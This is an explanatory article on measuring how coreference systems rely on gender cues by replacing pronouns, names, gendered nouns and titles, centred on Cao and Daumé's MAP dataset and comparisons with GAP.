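# Measuring gender bias in coreference systems by hiding pronouns, names, gendered nouns and titles

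## Coreference resolution and the gender cues in English text

Coreference resolution is the task of deciding which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. Programs that translate, search or answer questions need it. For example, a program can't use the sentence "She was born in Warsaw" to answer a question about Marie Curie until it has worked out who "she" is.

The textbook chapter *Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) introduces the task with a made-up news item. Victoria Chen, the finance chief of Megabucks Banking, sees her pay jump to $2.3 million as the 38-year-old becomes the company's president. The next sentence says that she came from a rival firm. Four expressions refer to the same person: "Victoria Chen", "her", "the 38-year-old" and "she". A coreference system has to find all four and group them, while keeping "Megabucks" and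 "the company" in a separate group. The earlier expression that a pronoun refers back to is its antecedent, so the antecedent of "her" is the text "Victoria Chen". The person that text refers to is called the referent.

Several clues help identify whom a pronoun refers to. A pronoun is more likely to refer to someone mentioned recently than to someone mentioned much earlier, and more likely to refer to a subject than an object. The meaning of the verb can also matter. Jurafsky and Martin observe that in "John telephoned Bill. He lost the laptop", readers typically take "he" to be John, but if "telephoned" is changed to "criticized", they take "he" to be Bill. Gender is another clue, but a risky one, because it often rests on a guess about someone the reader has never met. One way to test how much a reader or program relies on gender is to remove the gender cues from the text and see whether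 the answers get worse. Researchers call this kind of edit an ablation.

For a long time, coreference systems were specialised programs trained on text in which people had marked the right answers. General-purpose language models now do the same work, with mixed results. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, notes that specialised systems clearly beat language models in a 2025 competition on coreference in many languages. In Hartmann's own test, though, the best language model did better than most people at telling whether "they" in 174 Reddit comments meant a group, nobody in particular or one specific person. The model got 94.5% right, against 86.2% for the majority vote of the human annotators.

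### The two-choice question

Scoring full coreference is complicated because a system can miss an expression, split the mentions of one person into two groups, or merge the mentions of two people into one. Jurafsky and Martin list five common metrics that weigh these errors differently. Studies of gender cues often use a simpler task, in which a reader or program gets a passage with two names and one marked pronoun and decides which name the pronoun refers to.

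The score is accuracy, the number of right answers divided by the number of passages. Tossing a coin would score about 50%, so a score of 50% means the reader had no useful information. A fall from 90% to 70% therefore removes half of the reader's advantage over guessing.

### Four kinds of gender

"Gender" refers to several things in language, so researchers who hide gender cues in a test have to specify which of them they are hiding. In *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, Cao and Daumé (2021) distinguish four kinds of gender, a division they take from sociolinguistics.

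Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that other words have to agree with. It can have little to do with people. The German word "Mädchen" means "girl", but its grammatical gender is neuter, because of its ending.

Referential gender is gender that a text expresses about a particular person. English expresses it mostly through pronouns, including "he", "she", singular "they", and neopronouns (newer third-person pronouns such as "xe" and "ze"). Nouns can also express it, as when someone calls a particular man a policeman.

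Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, whether or not the word refers to a real person. "Mother" and "uncle" have it, and so do the terms of address "Mrs." and "Sir". Cao and Daumé give the example "Every son loves his parents". The sentence refers to no particular son, so referential gender does not apply, but the pronoun is still "his" because "son" is lexically male.

Social gender consists of the gender expectations people attach to roles, jobs, looks and behaviour. Many people who hear "My cousin is a librarian" will picture a woman, although neither "cousin" nor "librarian" specifies gender.

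Cao and Daumé hold that English has only the last three kinds of gender, not grammatical gender. English adjectives don't change form to match the noun, so the only candidate for grammatical gender is the match between "he" or "she" and its antecedent. They don't count that match as grammatical agreement, though they acknowledge that some linguists disagree. Jurafsky and Martin, by contrast, describe "he", "she" and "it" as marking grammatical genders. The dispute matters little for an ablation, because replacing "she" with "they" removes the same information whichever kind of gender "she" carries.

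The four kinds of gender can also differ from one another for a single person. Some men who perform in drag go by "she" on stage and "he" off it, so their referential gender changes with the setting.

First names are not on the list. Readers use a name as a cue to guess a person's social gender, and the guess can be wrong.

### Who visited her mother?

Cao and Daumé show how these cues work with a set of very similar sentences:

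- John and Mary visited her mother.
- Sue and Mary visited her mother.
- Liang and Aditya visited her mother.
- My brother and niece visited her mother.
- Mr. Hashimoto and Mrs. Iwu visited her mother.
- The nurse and the actor visited her mother.

Each sentence joins both people in one subject, so grammatical role gives no reason to prefer either. ("Her" could also refer to a third woman, but the two-choice question rules that out.) Nearly everything that leads a reader to an answer must come from how the sentence describes the two people.

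When a text mentions John and Mary and then uses "her", most readers will take the pronoun to mean Mary. Cao and Daumé break this inference into steps. The reader guesses each person's social gender from their name, infers the referential gender of "her", and then checks which person matches. The guess from the name is the weak step, because someone called John may go by "she". A reader may pick Mary only because they didn't consider this possibility.

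Many coreference systems have made the same guess, using lists that assign a gender to a name by counting the pronouns that occur with it in a large body of text. Cao and Daumé looked up 104 non-binary people from Wikipedia in the most widely used of these lists. Of the 41 who go by "they", the list labeled 39% as male and 32% as female. Even for those who go by "she" or "he", it was right only half the time. The figures show that errors fall on non-binary people, but they don't estimate the list's accuracy on names in general, because these are hard cases for any such list.

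With Sue and Mary, the reader follows the same steps, but both names match "her", so the gender cue in the text doesn't distinguish the two candidates.

Chinese given names written in Roman letters, such as Liang, don't usually signal gender strongly, and a reader unfamiliar with Indian names won't get a gender cue from Aditya either. A reader who knows that Aditya is a man's name can work out by elimination that the pronoun refers to Liang. So whether this sentence contains a usable gender cue depends on the reader, which complicates counting the cues in a text.

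Readers don't have to infer the genders of the brother and the niece from names. "Niece" has lexical gender because it means a female relative. Lexical gender is more reliable than a first name, though a speaker can still use a word that is wrong for the person. In the next sentence, the titles indicate the genders of Mr. Hashimoto and Mrs. Iwu. Without them, the sentence reads "Hashimoto and Iwu visited her mother", and most English readers can't tell whom "her" refers to.

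That leaves the nurse and the actor. A reader who expects nurses to be women will choose the nurse, but Cao and Daumé think most people will find this sentence the least clear of the set. The stereotype is only a tendency and gives no information about this particular nurse. "Actor" is also ambiguous, because it may be male by definition for speakers who call women "actresses", while others use it for both men and women. Two test sets from 2018, Winogender and WinoBias, consist of sentences that use occupations in this way.

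### Who gets hurt when the inference is wrong

Some search methods rank a page higher for a person's name if the page refers to that person often. Suppose a profile gives someone's name once and then uses "xe" thirty times. A coreference system that can't link "xe" to the name will count one reference instead of thirty-one, and the page will drop down the results or out of sight. Cao and Daumé describe this as a possible harm, not one they observed, but systems do have trouble with neopronouns. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) covers 20 language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. Most of the large ones recognised "he" and "she" more than 90% of the time, but even the best rarely got above 50% on neopronouns.

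In the first version of their paper, from 2020, Cao and Daumé imagine a program that extracts work history from résumés. If a candidate has transitioned and changed his pronouns, the program may fail to connect the older jobs to him, making him look less experienced than he is. A grammar checker might keep flagging errors in a third-person autobiography whose author uses the pronoun "hir".

Coreference errors can misgender people in translation, even when the pronouns are common ones. Spanish can leave out the subject of a verb, so a program translating into English has to supply "he" or "she" from context. Jurafsky and Martin cite an El País article about a female professor in which the program translated her words as something "he says". They attribute the mistake to faulty coreference.

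Doctors also run into pronoun errors with AI note-takers, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, Shah, Crowell and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 physicians who had taken part in a trial of one such tool at Stanford. One physician dictated a line about the patient before entering the room "just so it gets my pronouns right", because fixing them afterwards was harder. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* also reports wrong pronouns among the mistakes that clinicians described correcting. Neither study traces the errors to coreference, and a tool could instead have misheard a word or guessed from a name. Cao and Daumé acknowledge that it is hard to attribute a given harm to coreference because it usually runs as one part of a larger product.

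### Why GAP can't show how much gender helps

The best-known collection of two-name passages is GAP, short for Gendered Ambiguous Pronouns. In *Mind the GAP*, Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018) built it by searching Wikipedia for passages with a "he" or a "she" and two people of the same gender whom the pronoun might refer to. They excluded passages with a third plausible candidate nearby. In one example, a curler named Fujisawa joins Mari Motohashi's team and moves back to Kitami, where "she" had spent her junior days. Both are women, so the reader has to work out from "moving back" that "she" is Fujisawa.

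The raw search found nine masculine pronouns for every feminine one, so Webster and colleagues resampled to make the numbers equal. Three people then labelled each passage. The finished set has 4,454 passages, or 8,908 pronoun-name pairs. The pronoun refers to the first name in 1,979 passages, the second in 1,985 and neither in 490. Because the first two counts are nearly equal, a system gains no advantage by always picking the same position. The plain two-choice question omits the "neither" option.

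Webster and colleagues made GAP to test whether systems handle "he" better than "she" when gender can't help them. The systems did handle "he" better. The strongest existing one scored 67.2 on masculine pronouns and 62.2 on feminine ones in F1, which penalises both wrong links and missed ones. The researchers also tried a simple rule that uses only sentence structure, for instance by matching a pronoun in subject position with a name in subject position. Given just the two names to choose between, the rule scored 69.2 and random choice scored 49.0, so these passages contain a fair amount of evidence besides gender.

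GAP can't show how much gender helps a reader resolve pronouns, because the two people named in each passage have the same gender. Measuring a cue's contribution requires comparing answers with and without it. Changing "Mari Motohashi" to "M. Motohashi" hides her gender but removes nothing that distinguishes her from the other woman in the passage. A reader who relied entirely on gender would be guessing before and after the change, and one who ignored gender would do equally well both times, so neither reader's score would change.

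Comparing scores on GAP with scores on ordinary text, where the two candidates often differ in gender, gives only weak evidence of how much systems rely on gender cues. Cao and Daumé come close to this comparison when they suggest that systems' trouble with GAP is a sign that some of their success elsewhere comes from gender stereotypes. Webster and colleagues' results give that reading little support. They ran the same four systems on OntoNotes, a large annotated collection of news, conversation and web text in which nobody had matched the candidates by gender. Three of the four did slightly worse there than on GAP. The strongest scored 63.4 on links between pronouns and names, against 64.7 on GAP. The two collections differ in too many other ways for these scores to settle much in either direction, which is a good reason to hold the passage fixed and change only the cue.

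Cao and Daumé also find it unclear which notion of gender Webster and colleagues used when they required the two people in a GAP passage to have "the same" gender, and how they determined it. They might have meant the gender a person's name suggests or the pronouns the person goes by, and for some people those differ. For their own study, Cao and Daumé kept GAP's format but dropped the matching rule. They collected new Wikipedia passages in which the two names may or may not differ in gender, and called the dataset Maybe Ambiguous Pronoun (MAP).

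## How the edited texts are made

An ablation needs two versions of a passage that differ only in a gender cue, and writers don't normally supply both. Cao and Daumé had trouble finding even ordinary text that uses gender-neutral pronouns for a specific person, because many publications had only recently begun to allow them. The Washington Post added singular "they" to its style guide in late 2015, and the Associated Press did so in early 2017. Cao and Daumé therefore took passages with "he" and "she" and hid the gender cues.

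### Collecting the passages

Cao and Daumé say they collected MAP using GAP's method, except for the gender-matching rule. They don't list which of GAP's smaller rules they kept, but the full set gives a good idea of what the passages look like.

Webster and colleagues searched for passages with two names and a pronoun in one of three orders. In the most common order, both names come first, as when Preckwinkle criticizes Berrios for nepotism and the next statement is that the county's ethics rules "don't apply to him". The pronoun can also come between the names, as when McFerran has a horse farm and, after "his" death, John E. Green acquires it. In the third order, the pronoun comes before both names, as in a passage that begins "Judging that he is suitable to join the team" and then describes Butcher injecting Hughie with a special mix. Passages with both names first outnumbered the other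 two kinds combined by seven to one, and the researchers resampled to reduce the ratio to about three to one.

The two names in a passage had to have different main words, which are usually the surnames. The marked pronoun couldn't be a reflexive such as "herself", because English grammar usually determines who a reflexive refers to. Webster and colleagues also limited how many passages could come from one article. They balanced passages that mention the person the Wikipedia page is about against passages that don't, because pronouns on a page often refer to that person.

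The Preckwinkle passage shows how hard it is to enforce a gender-matching rule. Toni Preckwinkle, a Chicago politician, is a woman and Joseph Berrios is a man, so a reader who knows of them can tell from gender alone who "him" refers to. The passage gives only their surnames, which is presumably why the search didn't exclude it. MAP includes pairs like this by design.

Every MAP passage contains pronouns and names, but only 49% contain a gendered noun and 3% contain a title. Deleting titles therefore leaves 97% of the passages unchanged and can lower accuracy by at most three percentage points.

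### The four edits

Cao and Daumé hide the cues with four edits:

- They change "he" and "she", in all their forms, to "they", "xey" or "ze".
- They change each name to a random initial and a random surname, so that "Aditya Modi" might become "B. Hernandez".
- They change gendered nouns to neutral ones, for example "mother" to "parent".
- They delete terms of address such as "Mrs." and "Sir".

Each edit covers the whole passage, including pronouns that aren't being tested, because a "her" a few words later could otherwise reveal the answer. Cao and Daumé combine the edits to make ten versions of each passage, from the original text to the fully ablated text.

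English has few third-person singular pronouns, so an editor can list them from memory. Gendered nouns and titles need a longer list. Cao and Daumé merged many online lists, most of them written for people learning English, and filtered the result by hand. They published the list, and how they assembled it, alongside MAP. If such a list misses a gendered noun, the noun stays in the edited text and readers can still use it, so the experiment will understate how much they rely on gendered nouns.

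*Towards Lexical Gender Inference* (2022) points out that other research on gender bias also depends on ready-made word lists. It proposes a method that infers a noun's lexical gender automatically from online databases. The method was right more than 80% of the time on nouns drawn at random from a sample of Wikipedia. It could catch words that a fixed list leaves out, but an error rate near one in five would be a serious problem for an ablation, because the editor would miss some gendered nouns and rewrite some that carry no gender.

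There is more than one way to edit a name. Uppunda, Cochran and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Coreference Resolution for Processing Violent Death Narratives*, trained a coreference system to read accounts of violent deaths from a US government database, then tested a version of it on MAP. One of their rules for making training text shortens the first name and keeps the surname, so "John Smith" becomes "J. Smith". They say that MAP also shortens first names, but Cao and Daumé's description and example use random names.

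The difference matters when the person is famous or has relatives in the text. "L. Johnson, 36th President of the United States" is still recognisably Lyndon Johnson, so a reader who recognises him knows his gender. A random surname makes him harder to recognise, but it also removes information that has nothing to do with gender.

### One passage, edit by edit

Cao and Daumé illustrate the edits with a passage about Lyndon Johnson's sister. It introduces Mrs. Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt as the younger sister of Lyndon B. Johnson, the 36th president. Then it says that she was born in Stonewall, Texas, in 1910 and worked in the cataloging department of the Library of Congress before her brother went into politics. The reader has to decide whether "she" is Bobbitt or Johnson. These are all the changes:

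| Original text | Fully ablated text | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs. | (deleted) | term of address |
| Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt | M. Booth | name |
| sister | sibling | gendered noun |
| Lyndon B. Johnson | T. Schneider | name |
| she | they | pronoun |
| her | their | pronoun |
| brother | sibling | gendered noun |

Suppose an editor makes the changes one at a time, starting with the title. Deleting "Mrs." makes almost no difference, because "Rebekah" and "sister" still point to a woman. If the editor then changes "sister" and "brother" to "sibling", the first names remain, and most English readers will still match "she" with Rebekah rather than Lyndon.

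When the names become M. Booth and T. Schneider, the only openly gendered words left are "she" and "her". Neither name fits "she" better than the other, but Cao and Daumé expect readers to choose Booth, because people associate the presidency with men.

The last step turns "she" into "they". Cao and Daumé suggest that a reader must then rely on something like sentence structure (Booth is the subject of the first sentence and "they" is the subject of the next) or on whom the passage has mainly been about. A reader could also use an inference they don't mention. A president must have entered politics at some point, so the sibling who entered politics is Schneider, and "they" must be Booth, Schneider's sibling. The fully ablated passage therefore still has one right answer, which a reader can find without using gender.

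When only the pronouns are made neutral, a reader can still use gender to resolve them if a gendered noun describes how the two people are related. In the edited passage, "they" worked at the library before "their brother" entered politics. The brother must be Lyndon, because Rebekah is not male, so the library worker must be Rebekah.

The edits also change things besides gender. In the original text, both people have "Johnson" in their names, which supports the statement that they are related. The replacement names, "Booth" and "Schneider", don't suggest a family. The word "sibling" still shows the relationship here, but a passage that conveyed it only through the shared surname would lose that information.

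The edit also replaces "sister" and "brother", which referred to two different people, with the same word. "Sibling" now refers to Booth in the first sentence and to Schneider in the second. Coreference systems are good at linking repeated names, and a system that linked repeated nouns the same way could merge the two siblings into one person. Cao and Daumé don't report this happening.

The new pronoun, "they", can refer to two people as well as one. In the Bobbitt passage, "their sibling" makes the plural reading unlikely because the sibling is one of the two, but other passages may have nothing to rule it out. Uppunda and colleagues allowed four answers when they ran their systems on MAP: the first person, the second, both or neither. "Both" is a much more plausible answer for "they" than it was for "she".

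*Counter-GAP* (2023), a test set built by exchanging names that already occur in a passage, has two rules for excluding bad edits. The first excludes an edited passage that contradicts common knowledge, for example by changing the gender of a historical figure. The second excludes a passage if the edit changes the right answer or makes it impossible to determine. The Bobbitt passage satisfies the second rule, because Booth is still the right answer, but it might fail the first, because no US president has been named Schneider.

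### Where find-and-replace goes wrong

Cao and Daumé say that this kind of editing is "essentially impossible to do flawlessly". Their papers don't go through the grammar, so most of the difficulties below were found by working through the edits on English sentences, not taken from their account of what happened with MAP.

Pronouns cause trouble because "her" does two jobs. In "Liang saw her" it is an object and should become "them". In "Liang saw her mother" it is a possessive and should become "their". A program that always makes the same replacement will produce "Liang saw them mother" or "Liang saw their". "His" has a similar problem: "his book" becomes "their book", but "the book is his" becomes "the book is theirs". The editor has to know what each pronoun is doing in its sentence. One common set of forms looks like this:

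| Use in the sentence | she | he | they | xey | ze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| subject | she | he | they | xey | ze |
| object | her | him | them | xem | hir |
| before a noun | her | his | their | xyr | hir |
| standing alone | hers | his | theirs | xyrs | hirs |
| reflexive | herself | himself | themself | xemself | hirself |

With "ze" the problem of "her" disappears, because "hir" serves as both object and possessive.

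Verbs have to change to agree with the new pronoun. "She was" becomes "they were", and "she works" becomes "they work". The Bobbitt passage needs no verb changes because "worked" is the same after any subject. The verb form also depends on which pronoun the editor chooses. Cao and Daumé write "xey are" in their own prose, whereas "ze" normally takes a singular verb, as in "ze is". An editor who forgets the verb can produce "they was", which changes something other than gender, since a reader may stumble over it or may take the singular verb as a hint that "they" is one person.

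Contractions are harder still because "'s" can mean "is" or "has". "She's tired" should become "they're tired", but "she's left" should become "they've left". Cao and Daumé ran into a different problem with contractions. The software they used to split text into words separated "they're" correctly but often left "xey're" in one piece. A coreference system that gets "xey're" as a single unknown word is unlikely to recognise the pronoun in it.

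To replace names, the editor has to track which person each name refers to. A longer passage about Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt might also call her "Rebekah", "Bobbitt" or "Mrs. Bobbitt", and each of these has to become some form of M. Booth. If the passage then mentions "Johnson", the editor has to work out whether this is the president or his sister before her marriage. That is a coreference question, so the editor must solve part of the task to build the test. "Johnson City" should stay unchanged because it is a town in Texas. A mistake can give one person two names or two people the same name, and then readers will get the answer wrong for reasons unrelated to gender.

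Some gendered nouns have no good neutral counterpart. "Sister" can become "sibling" and "wife" can become "spouse", but for "niece" English has only "nibling", which many readers won't know. An editor has to replace "aunt" with a phrase such as "parent's sibling". "Queen" can also be part of a name, so an editor has to choose between changing "Queen Victoria" to "Monarch Victoria" and changing it to "Victoria".

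Cao and Daumé single out "actress" and "actor" as an asymmetric pair. Since some speakers use "actor" only for men, changing "actress" to "actor" hides the gender from some readers but suggests the wrong gender to others. "Performer" avoids this but is vaguer, since it also covers singers and jugglers. Editors also have to decide whether to replace "actor" where it appears in the original text. Leaving it may keep a male cue, while replacing it treats the word as gendered for everyone.

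Deleting a title can remove the only thing that distinguishes two people. For example, "Mr. Johnson and Mrs. Johnson" would become "Johnson and Johnson". GAP requires the two candidate names to have different main words, so such a pair can't be the two candidates, though it could still appear elsewhere in the text. Deleting "Mrs." also removes the information that a woman is or has been married, along with her gender.

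Cassidy Henry suggested to Cao and Daumé that they replace every title with "Mx." or "Dr." instead of deleting it. They mention the idea but didn't try it. "Mrs. Iwu" would become "Mx. Iwu", which keeps the polite form and the number of words. But "Mx." is much rarer than "Mrs.", so a system might handle it badly just because it is rare, and some readers would take it to mean that Iwu is non-binary. "Dr." is familiar, but it would imply that Iwu has a doctorate and would falsely link Iwu to any later mention of "the doctor". Neither title would distinguish Mr. Johnson from Mrs. Johnson. In MAP, the choice could hardly affect the overall score, because so few passages contain a title.

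### The cues that stay in the text

No word list covers social gender, and Cao and Daumé say they can't remove it because it can occur anywhere in a text. Deleting everything that might suggest a man or a woman would leave very little of most biographies. In the Bobbitt passage, all four edits leave in "36th President", which suggests a man, and work in a library, which may suggest a woman.

Even in the fully ablated text, where no pronoun, name, noun or title reveals gender, these remnants can still help a reader decide whom a pronoun refers to. Cao and Daumé argue that they can't, because the pronoun itself expresses no gender. That is true of a reader who compares each person with the pronoun, but a reader can also compare one stereotype with another. Suppose a passage describes M. Booth as a former quarterback and T. Schneider as a former ballet dancer, and then says that "they" became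 a nurse. Some readers would choose Schneider, without any help from the pronoun, because they think of ballet and nursing as things women do.

Assumptions about couples can also remain after editing. Cao and Daumé note that some people who hear "X's husband" will infer that X is a woman. "X's spouse" removes that hint, but some people will still assume that X and the spouse are of opposite genders. So if an edited text keeps its original pronouns and says "her spouse" and then "he", many readers will take "he" to be the spouse without considering anyone else. Uppunda and colleagues describe a coreference system that linked a "he" to the wrong person in a text about the death of a 50-year-old man. They attribute the error partly to a mistaken presumption about the man's sexual orientation.

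Sentence structure can also carry gender information. In Cao and Daumé's example, a text begins "Liang saw herself in the mirror" and later uses "He". Because "herself" has to refer to the subject of its own clause, even a reader who gets no gender cue from the name learns that Liang goes by "she". The reader will then assume that "He" refers to someone else. This is usually right, but Liang may use both pronouns, or the writer may have misgendered Liang.

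Changing Liang's name doesn't help, because "B. Hernandez saw herself" shows the same thing about Hernandez. The pronoun edit does hide the contrast, by turning "herself" into "themself" and "He" into "They", but it also hides the gender of every other pronoun. Cao and Daumé say that any way of removing the syntactic cue itself would be circular. To remove only the cue about Liang, an editor would first have to decide that "herself" refers to Liang, which is the kind of decision the test is supposed to measure.

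## Which comparison isolates which cue

Cao and Daumé arrange their ten versions of each passage in two series, so that they can measure a cue from both ends. In one series they start from the fully ablated text and add cues back. In the other they start from the original text and remove one cue at a time. Each series has five versions:

| Version | Pronouns | Names | Gendered nouns | Titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
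| **Adding back** | | | | |
| Fully ablated text | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| Pronouns only | kept | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| Pronouns and names | kept | kept | hidden | hidden |
| Pronouns and nouns | kept | hidden | kept | hidden |
| Pronouns and titles | kept | hidden | hidden | kept |
| **Removing** | | | | |
| Original text | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Neutral pronouns | hidden | kept | kept | kept |
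| Hidden names | kept | hidden | kept | kept |
| Neutral nouns | kept | kept | hidden | kept |
| No titles | kept | kept | kept | hidden |

In the adding-back series, "he" and "she" return first and stay. Names, gendered nouns and titles then return one at a time, each on top of the pronouns alone. The comparisons are subtractions:

| Accuracy on | minus accuracy on | is meant to measure |
|---|---|---|
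| Pronouns only | Fully ablated text | social gender |
| Pronouns and names | Pronouns only | names, with few other cues |
| Pronouns and nouns | Pronouns only | gendered nouns, with few other cues |
| Pronouns and titles | Pronouns only | titles, with few other cues |
| Original text | Neutral pronouns | any use of gender |
| Original text | Hidden names | names, with all other cues present |
| Original text | Neutral nouns | gendered nouns, with all other cues present |
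| Original text | No titles | titles, with all other cues present |

Four edits, each on or off, allow sixteen versions. The ten above include all eight with gendered pronouns, but only two of the eight with neutral pronouns. Whether the six missing versions matter for MAP depends on how gender cues interact. Some experiments run every combination. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), for example, covers 27 combinations of three kinds of prompt constraint, all on the same 164 programming problems.

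### The argument about social gender

The most ambitious subtraction compares the fully ablated text with the same text after "he" and "she" return. Cao and Daumé argue that any difference between the two can only come from social gender. Their argument has four premises:

1. The two texts differ only in their pronouns.
2. In the fully ablated text the pronoun has no gender, so gender information elsewhere in the passage can't help a reader resolve it.
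3. In the pronoun-only text, the edits have removed lexical and referential gender from everything except the pronouns, and English has no grammatical gender.
4. The list of four kinds of gender is complete.

If all four hold, a reader who does better with "she" than with "they" must be matching "she" against social gender. In the Bobbitt passage, the reader would be using the stereotype about presidents to rule out T. Schneider.

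Cao and Daumé acknowledge that the fourth premise is an assumption. Other scholars divide gender differently. Ackerman (2019), in *Syntactic and cognitive issues in investigating gendered coreference*, proposes three tiers that combine grammatical, cognitive, social and biological aspects. Using different labels wouldn't necessarily make the argument fail, but finding a source of gender information that fits none of the four kinds would. Recognising a particular person may be such a source, since a reader who knows that Lyndon Johnson went by "he" is using a fact about one man rather than an expectation about presidents. Cao and Daumé saw this problem and asked their human readers whether they recognised anyone in the passage or the events it describes.

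The third premise has a bigger problem, because restoring the pronouns restores all of them. A system can then use a nearby "herself" to rule out a candidate by referential gender, without relying on any stereotype. Because of such passages, the difference overestimates the effect of social gender.

The first two premises can also fail. Replacing "she" with "xey" hides a gender cue, but people and programs may not know how to read "xey", which would again make the difference too large. The difference is too small if readers of the fully ablated text compare one stereotype with another, as when they link a former ballet dancer with a later career in nursing. They are then using social gender in both texts, so the subtraction cancels some of its effect. The difference is therefore evidence about social gender, but not a pure measurement of it.

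### A match needs two parts

Gender can help a reader choose between two people only if the pronoun is gendered and something indicates the gender of at least one candidate. "John and Mary visited her mother" meets both conditions. "H. Martinez and R. Modi visited her mother" has a gendered pronoun, but the initials and surnames don't indicate either person's gender. In "John and Mary visited their mother", the names suggest genders but the pronoun doesn't.

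This follows from the matching rule that Cao and Daumé quote from Ackerman. Under that rule, a pronoun and a candidate match in gender if they agree on at least one level of the reader's mental representation of gender. If the pronoun has no gender, the reader has nothing to compare on any level.

Making the pronouns neutral also disables the gender cues in names, nouns and titles, because those cues work by matching a pronoun's gender. Cao and Daumé therefore treat the drop in accuracy from the original text to the neutral-pronoun text as a measure of any use of gender, not of pronouns alone. The drops from different edits shouldn't be added together either, because the edits can break the same match. If accuracy drops by 30 points when an editor hides the pronouns, and by 30 points when the editor keeps the pronouns but hides everything they could match, gender contributed 30 points in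 total, not 60.

Readers can use gender without matching it to a pronoun. In the Bobbitt passage, "their brother" separates Rebekah from Lyndon even though "their" has no gender. Hiding names or nouns can therefore change the score even when the pronouns are already neutral, so the six versions that Cao and Daumé didn't run could be informative. One of them makes both the pronouns and the nouns neutral but keeps the names and titles. A researcher could compare its score with that of the neutral-pronoun version to find out how often readers use gendered nouns when the pronouns are neutral.

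### When two cues do the same job

A coreference system can match a pronoun to a name by gender only when both are visible. A name and a title can each indicate a person's gender, so hiding only one of them may have little effect, even if the system uses both.

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have the same problem. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a method for finding which parts of a network produce a particular output. The researcher saves some of the network's internal values from a run on one prompt and inserts them into a run on another. This can damage a run that was working or repair one that wasn't. If the output needs both part A and part B, damaging either one spoils it, but repairing only one doesn't restore it. If either part is enough, repairing one restores the output, but damaging only one has no effect.

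Removing a gender cue from the original text is like damaging a working run, and adding one to the ablated text is like repairing a broken one. In an invented example, a reader sees 100 passages like "Mr. John Hashimoto and Mrs. Mary Iwu visited her mother". The reader always answers correctly when a name or a title shows whom "her" matches, and guesses otherwise.

| Version (pronoun kept throughout) | Names | Titles | Right answers out of 100 |
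|---|---|---|---|
| Original | kept | kept | 100 |
| No titles | kept | hidden | 100 |
| Hidden names | hidden | kept | 100 |
| Pronouns only | hidden | hidden | 50 |

Removing only the titles or only the names doesn't lower the score, because the remaining cue, "Mary" or "Mrs.", still matches "her". A researcher who ran only these two tests would conclude that the system uses neither cue. But hiding both lowers the score by 50 points, and restoring either one to the pronoun-only text recovers all 50. A researcher who only adds cues back would therefore attribute 50 points to names and another 50 to titles, although the two together are worth only 50.

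The Shapley value, a method from game theory, is one way to divide the credit. It averages each cue's contribution over every order in which the cues could be added. If names are added first, they contribute 50 and titles contribute nothing. If titles are added first, the figures are reversed. Each cue therefore gets 25, which gives the correct total of 50. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) likewise points out that removing one item at a time gives a value of zero to each of two items that do the same job, while their Shapley values are equal and above zero.

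The Shapley value has the drawback of needing a score for every combination of cues. MAP includes all eight combinations of names, nouns and titles when the pronouns keep their gender, so anyone with those eight scores could calculate the value for these three cues. Cao and Daumé's own comparisons add a cue to the pronoun-only text, which shows what it contributes when added first, or remove it from the original text, which shows what it contributes when added last.

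If adding names to the ablated text helps a great deal but removing them from the original hardly matters, something else in the original probably provides the same information. In MAP this will more often be a gendered noun than a title, because nearly half the passages have a gendered noun. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same reasoning to classify connections inside a language model. A connection has a substitute if its effect shows up only when the researcher repairs a broken run, and is one of several that the output needs together if its effect shows up only when the researcher damages a working run.

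When a name is hidden, a title may make up for only part of what the name gave the reader. Removing the name will then have a small effect that understates how much the reader normally uses it. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a similar case, in which network components take over when a researcher disables another component but make up for only about 70% of the loss.

### Correcting for rare cues

Redundancy is one reason a removal test can miss a cue, and rarity is another. The two need different remedies. The three-point limit on titles, which appear in 3% of MAP passages, comes from a general rule:

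*overall fall = share of passages with the cue × fall among those passages*

The overall score could fall by three points only if a reader got every passage with a title right before the edit and every one wrong after it. A reader who instead started guessing when the title was removed would fall from 100% to 50% on those passages, or 1.5 points overall. By the same calculation, the drop would be at most 24.5 points for gendered nouns, which appear in 49% of passages, and 50 points for names, which appear in all of them. Even if the three kinds of cue were equally useful whenever they occurred, names would look far more important than titles in the overall scores.

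Suppose a test has 1,000 passages, 30 of which contain a title. A reader gets 900 right in the original version, including 27 of the 30. After an editor deletes the titles, 10 of those 27 answers become wrong and no others change. Overall accuracy falls from 90% to 89%, but accuracy on the 30 affected passages falls from 90% to 57%, a loss of 33 points. Now suppose all 1,000 passages contain names, and hiding them makes 50 correct answers wrong. The overall loss is five times as large as it was for titles, but the loss among affected passages is only five points.

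Both ways of counting are valid. The overall figure measures how much titles matter in text like Wikipedia, where they are rare. It wouldn't apply to a newspaper that puts a title before every surname. The figure for affected passages measures how much readers depend on a title when there is one, which is closer to what reliance means.

However, dropping the 970 unaffected passages adds no evidence. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) show in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that discarding items whose scores don't change increases the measured difference but leaves the signal-to-noise ratio the same. The remaining sample is small: with 10 errors in 30 passages, a 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 17% to 53%. Measuring the effect of titles more precisely would require more passages that contain them.

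### Steady scores, changed answers

Even among affected passages, accuracy can hide much of an edit's effect, so Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) used several measures in *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*. They edited 285 examples from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles that readers have to solve from meaning. The seven types of edit included changing the tense and swapping names for names of the opposite gender, and none changed the right answer.

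Abdou and colleagues calculate the accuracy difference by subtracting accuracy on the original examples from accuracy on the edited versions of those same examples. Using the same examples matters because some edits can't be made to all of them. For instance, they could switch gender in only 155 of the 285 examples. If those 155 happened to be easier than the rest, comparing them with all 285 originals would understate how much the switch reduced accuracy.

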